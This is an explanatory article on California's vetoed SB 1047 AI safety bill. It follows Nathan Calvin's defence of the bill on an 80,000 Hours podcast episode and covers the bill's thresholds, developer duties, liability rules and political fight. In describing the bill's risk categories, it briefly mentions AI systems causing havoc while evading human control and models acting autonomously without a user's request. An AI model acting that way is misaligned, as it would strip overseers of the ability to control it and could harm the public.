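# Nathan Calvin on California's SB 1047: The 80,000 Hours Interview and the AI Safety Bill It Defended

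## The interview and the political fight over the bill

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan and to test their models for the ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers who neglected these duties could have been taken to court if a catastrophe followed.

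Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped draft the bill, defended it on episode 199 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large social problems. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, interviewed him on 19 August 2024, and the episode came out on 29 August, after the lower house had voted and a month before the governor decided. Calvin was then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit. The Action Fund sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group later renamed Encode, where Calvin became general counsel. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write a bill and campaigns for it, so Calvin was speaking for one side of the debate.

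### What the bill was about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and is usually very expensive to train. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Calvin said the largest models with known figures, such as GPT-4, used around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

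Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It changes the model's weights and needs far less compute than the original training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run or fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

Calvin said that the bill built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and took three risks from it. AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that they could not have made before. It might enable severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. AI systems might also cause havoc on their own while evading human control.

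In his shortest summary, Calvin said the bill turned promises into law. Leading developers had made voluntary commitments on matters such as cybersecurity and testing for serious risks, first to the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 1047 would attach legal consequences to breaking them. This summary accurately describes the bill's safety plans. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the legislature on 23 July that the plans were "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. But the summary leaves out other parts of the bill. When Rodriguez asked what the bill added to the executive order, Calvin pointed to mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and liability.

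### From outline to final vote

Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 as an "intent bill", a statement of aims without working provisions. According to Calvin, Wiener had become interested in the subject through conversations in the city, and the three sponsors joined when he looked for organisations to help turn the outline into detailed legislation. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records two Assembly committees approving it 8–0 and 9–1 in the following weeks.

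The biggest rewrite came on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Attorney General could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks (updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board that grew from five members to nine. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They would publish redacted safety plans instead of filing plans with the division. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model had no duties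 under the bill.

Calvin gave two reasons for dropping the regulator. Critics had made "some fair points" about whether a state could find the money and technical talent to run one, and California had a record budget deficit. Calvin thought the bill had improved on the whole. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary generally friendly to the bill, was more critical of the changes. It said that limiting the Attorney General to cases of actual or imminent harm "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill, because the state could no longer sue over negligent precautions alone.

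The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. The final record has the vote at 48–16, though Wiener's office had announced 49–15 that day in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate had to agree to the changes and did so on 29 August by 30–9. Votes against the bill in the Senate had risen from one to nine while the bill was getting milder. Calvin had noticed that opposition outside the chamber also seemed to grow louder with each round of amendments.

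### Who took which side

The bill's best-known supporters were the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth". Calvin also named as supporters the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the service employees' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and two AI startups, Imbue and Notion. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also backed the bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

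Most of their employers opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, as did the technology trade associations. According to Calvin, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed many of the risks as science fiction. The loudest opponent, in Calvin's view, was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had invested in nearly a hundred AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would burden startups, favour closed models over open ones, drive companies out of California and violate the US Constitution.

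The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents in June. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, feared that it would entrench the largest developers. The Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association also registered as opponents, which suggests that part of the opposition came from business groups that routinely oppose new regulation of any kind. The list of supporters is also slanted, since many of them are small AI safety organisations.

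The opposition that hurt Calvin most came from Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited a letter by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, who had argued that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" and open-source development. On 15 August members of California's delegation in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Four days later House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the new amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Changing the details was unlikely to win over critics who objected to the bill's basic design. Wiener, who told Fortune (2024) in July that the fight resembled the Jets against the Sharks, admitted that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

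### Anthropic, OpenAI and their letters

Several people, including Rodriguez, took Anthropic's July letter as opposition. Calvin corrected her, saying the company was neutral and had promised active support if the legislature made certain changes. He was formally right, since Anthropic headed its letter "Support if Amended", a position the Assembly committee lists separately from both "Opposition" and "Oppose Unless Amended". But the letter was less favorable than "neutral" implies. Anthropic wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form", promised support only if the legislature adopted all of its amendments, and asked for a substantially different law. It wanted the state to leave the content of safety plans to the companies, punish dishonesty about them, and otherwise rely on the threat of liability after a catastrophe to make the plans good. Anthropic reasoned that nobody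 yet knew which precautions worked, so officials who prescribed them might well prescribe the wrong ones.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Limited civil penalties to harm or imminent risk; kept court orders (injunctions) available before harm |
| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to an existing agency |
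| Quality of the safety plan to count in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| No mention of perjury or criminal penalties | Removed perjury |
| No rules on uniform pricing of compute and models | Removed them |
| Fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Set it at $10 million |
| No customer-identity checks by cloud providers | Kept them |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
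| Narrower whistleblower rules, with contractors left out | Eased the rules for contractors; kept most of the rest |

On the day of the interview, Calvin said that "a good fraction" of the requests had gone through. He hoped that Anthropic would now support the bill but allowed that it might say something positive short of full support, which it did. On 21 August the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei thought the burden was feasible for companies like Anthropic. He still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions over any part of the bill before harm had occurred, and about the complicated mix of agency guidance, binding audit rules and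 auditors who would have to judge "reasonable care".

Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 a year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill. It praised SB 53's disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That criticism is hard to reconcile with the August letter, in which Amodei had welcomed the amended SB 1047 for requiring safety plans "whose details are up to them". The criticism fits the July 2024 version of the bill better than the version that reached the governor.

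OpenAI's letter bears the same date as Amodei's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the company supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on safe development, but that the federal government should handle the national security and competitiveness questions raised by frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This is nearly true. Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing rules about weapons risks, but he disputed none of the duties themselves and proposed no amendment. He also cited the White House commitments, which Calvin wanted to make binding, as evidence that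 federal efforts were already under way.

Two companies in the same city, both of which the bill would have covered, disagreed in the same week about whether they could accept it. Anthropic's letter is the better evidence of how burdensome the bill would have been, because the company had gone through the text clause by clause and had used a comparable plan for two product launches.

### Would founders have gone to prison?

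When Rodriguez asked what people got most wrong about the bill, Calvin first cited the claim that it would send startup founders to prison. The startup incubator Y Combinator had made the claim most strongly, writing that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The criminal element of the opponents' claim had a basis in the bill. The June text required a developer to submit a certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury" within 30 days of first releasing a covered model. According to the official digest in the April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would expand the scope of the crime of perjury.

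The critics misdescribed the crime of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered on 1 July that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Brookings checked this against California law and agreed. A prosecutor must show that the defendant willfully stated as true something they knew to be false. A developer who honestly said that the plan was sound but failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. Most founders would not have had to sign anything, because they would have fallen below the bill's $100 million threshold.

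Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument in August. Its lawyers conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but said that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning that a person is willing to do the act and knows the relevant facts. They argued that officers would have to swear to inherently vague matters, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause or the risk that the safety plan would fall short. Officers might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster, and company lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless to readers. The fear of prosecution looks exaggerated, since honestly omitting a risk is not knowingly making a false statement. The prediction about defensive paperwork is more plausible, and it could hold even if Wiener's definition of perjury is correct. Brookings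 also noted a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, though perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer.

The August amendments had settled the dispute legally by the time Calvin spoke. They replaced the sworn certificate with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General, which fell under existing rules on false documents, so Calvin could write that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference. Its value was mostly political, and it came only after founders had been hearing about prison for months.

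### Why the opponents fought so hard

Calvin thought the bill was modest and found the ferocity of the opposition puzzling. He said many opponents cared less about the bill itself than about what might follow. They saw it as a first step towards shutting down AI development, or expected other states to copy California, and wanted to "slam the door shut on model-level regulation". He also said that companies like to say they want regulation, but have in mind a rule that makes their competitors do what they themselves already do and lets them certify their own compliance.

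The opponents' letters support part of this. Andreessen Horowitz stated as a matter of principle that American law regulates technology when it reaches consumers and leaves developers largely free before that, and that SB 1047 "crosses that rubicon". The California Chamber of Commerce made the same distinction between a technology and its uses. Both therefore openly opposed regulation at the model level. The fear of an eventual shutdown does not appear in these letters and was Calvin's guess.

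Anthropic offered another explanation in July, attributing the breadth of the opposition largely to provisions that had little to do with catastrophe, such as the pricing rules. In August Amodei wrote that the bill had so many opponents partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process", referring to collateral damage from burdensome rules. The two explanations fit different opponents. Removing the stray provisions changed Anthropic's position, but a week after the amendments *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) still called the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work.

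### The polls and the veto

Both sides claimed public support. Rodriguez recalled a poll in which about three quarters of Californians backed the bill, and after the Assembly vote Calvin said that "the vast majority of Californians" did. Rodriguez's figure matches a survey by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety, in which 77% supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times in July and August, and support rose from 59% to 65% and then 70%. In the last poll, the institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions.

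The California Chamber of Commerce's poll had nearly the opposite result, with 28% supporting the bill and 46% opposing it. Its question mentioned a new state agency, small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, and companies leaving the state. The August amendments removed the agency. The fines were a percentage of the cost of building a covered model, so a startup could face them only after spending more than $100 million to train a model, or at least $10 million to fine-tune one that was already covered.

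The Chamber's wording was more misleading, but the sponsors' side also asked about the bill's most attractive parts and left out the costs. The results support the claim that Californians liked the idea of mandatory safety tests. But support differed by about forty points between the two descriptions of the bill, which suggests that few Californians had a settled opinion of SB 1047 itself. Calvin therefore overstated the evidence when he said "vast majority".

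Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while the legislature could still act on them. Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". An override needed two thirds of each house, but the bill had received only 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly, and the 30 November deadline passed without an override.

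In the interview, Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" that the Assembly would pass the bill, which it did, and he made no prediction about the governor. He also acknowledged that the bill might fail. He pointed out that Wiener had just passed a bill that spared prosecutors from having to prove that a burgled car had been locked, and that even that bill had taken at least three attempts.

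## Which models the bill covered and what their developers had to do

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. This cost excluded salaries and data. Developers had to calculate it from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, rather than from what they had paid, so a company that used its own data centres counted them as if it had rented them.

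Whether a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered can depend on the price of computing power. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible speed for Nvidia's H100, which AI developers used widely at the time. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $139 million, and a model just above 10^26 operations is covered. At $1, the same run costs about $69 million, and the equally capable model is not covered. The cost reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at about $1.44 per chip-hour.

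Actual H100 prices have stayed above that. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put a one-year rental at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that a transaction index was at $2.74 in mid-October.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above $100 million? |
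|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (assumed) | $69 million | No |
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $118 million | Yes |
| $2.00 (assumed) | $139 million | Yes |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | $163 million | Yes |
| $2.74 (October 2026) | $190 million | Yes |

The H100 became more expensive because of a shortage, but newer chips do more work for the money. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows chip performance per dollar growing by 49% a year since 2023. If cloud prices followed that trend, the $139 million run would cost about $93 million a year later. The bill did not specify which chip's price to use and left the cost to the developer's reasonable assessment, so two honest developers near the threshold could have reached different answers.

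### Fine-tuned models and changes to the thresholds

A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In the summary she added to the episode, Rodriguez mentioned only the cost, saying that anyone who spent $10 million or more would be responsible for the result. On the assumptions above, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a company could have spent four times Rodriguez's figure without taking on a developer's duties. The $10 million condition would have mattered only if a chip-hour cost less than 48 cents.

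The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already questioned the operations threshold for fine-tuning in June. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee pointed out that the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety through further training almost a third as large as the original run. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee concluded. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training samples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens.

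The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. The original developer had to take into account "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model. The definition listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out the cheap modifications most people could afford to make. Other clauses required developers to test for unsafe modifications and set no minimum cost, so the legislature probably did not intend the gap.

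From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change both operations thresholds each year, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members would include people from the open-source community and the AI industry, specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and two academics. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

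### The duties in order

The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", and the definition covered four kinds of event:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence;
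- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity suited to the risk, including the risk from skilled and well-funded attackers, and a way to shut the model down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, and the developer had to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure. The rule did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the claim in Fei-Fei Li's letter that the shutdown requirement applied to open-source models was wrong, and the bill's final text supports him.

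The third requirement before training was to write a safety and security protocol, the plan at the centre of the bill. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the plan. The tests had to account for what people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it, removing its safeguards or connecting it to other tools. The bill did not specify which tests to run or what counted as passing. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the plan.

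Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied to use inside the company, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company had to assess an unreleased model before its own programmers could use it in their work. Neither Calvin nor Rodriguez mentioned that the duties could apply before the public had any access.

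Each year after release, the developer had to review its protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the first release or non-exempt use, and then once a year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These were events such as the theft of a model's weights, the failure of a critical safety control, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

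Developers had to publish their protocol and the auditor's report, but could redact either to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full versions. Rodriguez mistakenly told listeners that developers would have to publish the results of their safety tests. They had to keep the results, with enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available and five years longer. The public would have learned what a company planned to test and whether an auditor thought it had kept to the plan, but not necessarily what the tests had found.

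### Whistleblowers and computing clusters

The whistleblower rules covered risks from AI models of any cost, although Rodriguez also said that every provision applied only to models above the cost thresholds. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if the company had broken no law, and could not retaliate against them for doing so. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing these risks. But the rules bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so they did not protect staff at a startup with only small models.

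Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who complained, and share the complaints every quarter with directors and officers who were not involved.

The bill placed separate duties on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources. These checks gave the state a way to find a developer that had not come forward.

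### Compliance costs and startups

Calvin thought compliance would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, or about $1.4 million to $12.5 million for the $139 million run above. He had asked people familiar with the work but gave no breakdown, so this is a rough estimate from an interested party. His better evidence was that leading companies already did much of what the bill required. He cited the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks and safety testing. But the bill also required a yearly outside audit and a signed statement to the Attorney General, which went beyond a company's own report.

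Some of these costs, such as the audit and the written plan, probably grow more slowly than the cost of the training run. They would have burdened a developer just over the threshold most and the leading companies less, since those companies' spending has since far exceeded it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 100 times the $100 million threshold.

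Calvin argued that developers had little to fear from liability if the risks turned out not to be real. Rodriguez replied that it seemed dismissive to treat the bill as free in that case. Calvin then compared the cost to insurance, which people buy without being certain that their house will burn down. The comparison is a reasonable argument for accepting the cost, but it also means Rodriguez was right that developers would pay even if the risks weren't real.

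Critics also called the bill a form of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that protects the companies it is supposed to control, because they said only established companies could afford the tests. Calvin answered that Wiener had added the $100 million condition partly because of this criticism. He said a company that can spend $100 million on training can afford safety tests, even if some people in San Francisco might call a company worth $20 billion a startup. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise found that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

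The bill placed no testing duties on a small company building an application on someone else's model, which answers the objection that it would burden startups directly. Its costs fell on the largest developers, most of which opposed it. Calvin took more seriously the concern that the bill might hurt startups indirectly, if larger developers stopped releasing the open models that startups build on. He accepted that people could raise this concern in good faith.

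### Too early to regulate?

Rodriguez asked whether the campaign was using up political will on a bill that might look badly designed within six to twelve months. Calvin was uncertain but preferred to think of political capital as a muscle that grows with use. The campaign had brought in allies such as the SEIU, though he admitted the opposition had grown stronger too. He also argued that the computing power used in training was growing so fast that a government waiting for clear proof of danger would act too late.

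Calvin's main answer was that the bill would age well because it left the details open. He said that developers had to take reasonable care and think about cybersecurity, which would still be relevant in two years, and that they would put into effect any standards published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This last point overstates the bill, which required developers only to "consider" NIST guidance along with other sources. The weaker wording gave companies more room to adapt but made their duties harder to predict. Calvin's argument holds better for the protocol than for the audits, since the state agency still had to write binding audit rules by 2027 for a practice with little history.

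### Is size the right test?

Calvin accepted that the thresholds were arbitrary "in the way that lots of laws are arbitrary". A speed limit of 65 miles an hour could just as well be 63 or 72. A perfect rule would depend on the traffic, but drivers need a number they can follow. A law that applied to any model judged dangerous would leave startups unsure whether it covered them.

He also gave a reason for setting the threshold at 10^26, a figure that came from Biden's executive order and represented the next generation of models. He said there was good evidence that models of the existing size were not extremely dangerous, but nobody knew what much larger ones would be able to do. The European Union chose 10^25 for its own AI law. The Assembly committee thought California's threshold could prove too high, because better data and designs might make a 10^25 model dangerous, or too low, because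 10^26 models might be harmless and overwhelm the regulator.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to basic functions when a large model performed them.

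Calvin had already conceded in the interview that the bill would miss some dangerous models, calling this "just definitely true". He defended the cost threshold by arguing that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California law, so the state should focus on projects large enough for a law to influence. This argument is convincing for a $10,000 model but much less so for a specialised model that costs $20 million, because a company with that budget is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

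Newsom's argument also has a gap, because he proposed no test for choosing which models to cover. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover more models. He wanted regulators to look at a system's actual risks, but those are unknown until someone tests the model, and the bill used the threshold to determine which developers had to test. His complaint about sensitive data and high-risk settings is about a different kind of harm than the mass casualties the bill addressed.

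### What happened to the largest models

Calvin expected models above 10^26 operations to arrive "sometime in 2025", and he was right. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first in its data. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6×10^26 operations, which would cost about $640 million on the assumptions used above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have followed at 1.5×10^26, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative, and speculative figures in its main database can be wrong by a factor of thirty in either direction. Without the developers' own totals, outsiders would have struggled to check who was covered.

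The computing used to train the largest models has grown less than Calvin's account suggested. He described each GPT generation as a hundredfold increase, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much computing as GPT-4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. Companies keep many of their figures secret, so there may be larger runs.

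A bigger problem for a fixed threshold is the number of models that exceed it. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. SB 1047 allowed for raising it, but only from 2027.

Calvin also described the bill as a bet that powerful AI would remain very expensive and that better algorithms would cut the computing power needed by a single-digit multiple each year. If efficiency suddenly improved 10,000-fold, he said, the bill would not do much.

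No such leap appears in Epoch AI's data, but even when Calvin spoke, powerful models cost less to train than the threshold implied. He said that Anthropic arguably had the best AI system in the world, which was then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that training it took about 3.6×10^25 operations, and Amodei said it had cost "a few $10M's". Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month as Grok-3, cost a similar amount. Neither model would have met either of the bill's conditions for coverage.

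Size has also become a less reliable guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Reasoning models weaken the link further because they do extra computing while working out an answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, but this is weak evidence about the cost of training one.

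These figures measure general ability, not the ability to help cause a catastrophe, so they do not show that anyone can now train a catastrophically dangerous model cheaply. Calvin's bet has therefore not failed. But the figures support Newsom's doubt about using size as a stand-in for risk, and the fixed $100 million cost floor would have made the problem hard to correct. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 in 2027, but the cost floor would still have exempted a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

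## Liability for catastrophic harm and its effect on open-weight models

SB 1047 relied on negligence law to decide when a developer was to blame. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused them actual damage. The duty was not new. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

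Under strict liability, a defendant can owe damages no matter how careful it was, as when a company sells a product with a manufacturing defect. Wiener rejected this kind of automatic liability for AI developers, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that a developer would not be liable merely because someone had used its model to cause harm.

He was right about most of the bill, but the ban on release was worded more strictly. A developer could not release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention what the developer knew or how well it had tested. A court might have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but a company that tested thoroughly and still missed a serious danger could not have relied on a court doing so.

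Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. A covered model or a derivative of one had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Calvin explained in his August note that the drafters chose the words "ordinary person" deliberately. If a model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon, the harm would count even though the papers were public. The bill also excluded harm done by other software if the model had not materially added to that software's ability to do it, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

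To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

The California Legislature made these factors "relevant but not conclusive". The factors partly addressed the Senate Judiciary Committee's warning in April that developers might struggle to interpret the bill because the word "reasonable" appeared in so many places. The comparison with other developers would have let the most careful companies raise the standard for the rest, but if all developers were careless, it would also have made them look better.

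### What the Attorney General could seek

| Situation | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| A violation, with no harm or imminent threat | A court order (injunction) or a declaration that the developer had broken the law |
| A violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety | The same, plus civil penalties |
| A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft | The same, plus damages, including punitive damages |

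The bill set a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The money would have gone to a state law enforcement fund. Rodriguez told listeners that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose model caused a critical harm, but the bill required only a violation that injured one person.

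A $10 million penalty is only 2% of the smallest property loss that counted as a critical harm. Developers had more to fear from damages, which the bill did not cap. The bill also voided any contract that shifted liability to users, and it allowed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability.

The August amendments softened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the July version let the state seek orders to modify, shut down or delete models that developers controlled. The amendments removed the references to shutdown and deletion, but the final text still allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case. Calvin wrote that courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable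 injury.

### Did ordinary law already reach AI developers?

Calvin thought many people in the AI industry wrongly believed that nobody could sue them over a catastrophe. He suspected they were generalising from Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He said no general rule of this kind protects software. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence, so anyone else the model harms can still sue.

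The point about licences is sound, and the Civil Code supports the claim of a general duty. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is much narrower in practice, because contracts govern most software use and courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss where a contract applies. These limits don't protect a developer much if a model contributes to deaths or injuries among people who never used it. They might matter more after a cyberattack on a power grid, where much of the damage could be lost business.

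Calvin said only that there was "a very real argument" that such lawsuits could exist. They could fail for several reasons. Victims would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, though the industry has few settled safety standards. They would also have to show that the model made a difference to an attacker who might have succeeded without it.

Victims may also struggle to hold a developer liable because courts sometimes find that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. Courts are less likely to find this when the foreseeable risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Victims would therefore have a much stronger case against a developer whose tests had shown that its model could help attackers than against one whose tests had found nothing.

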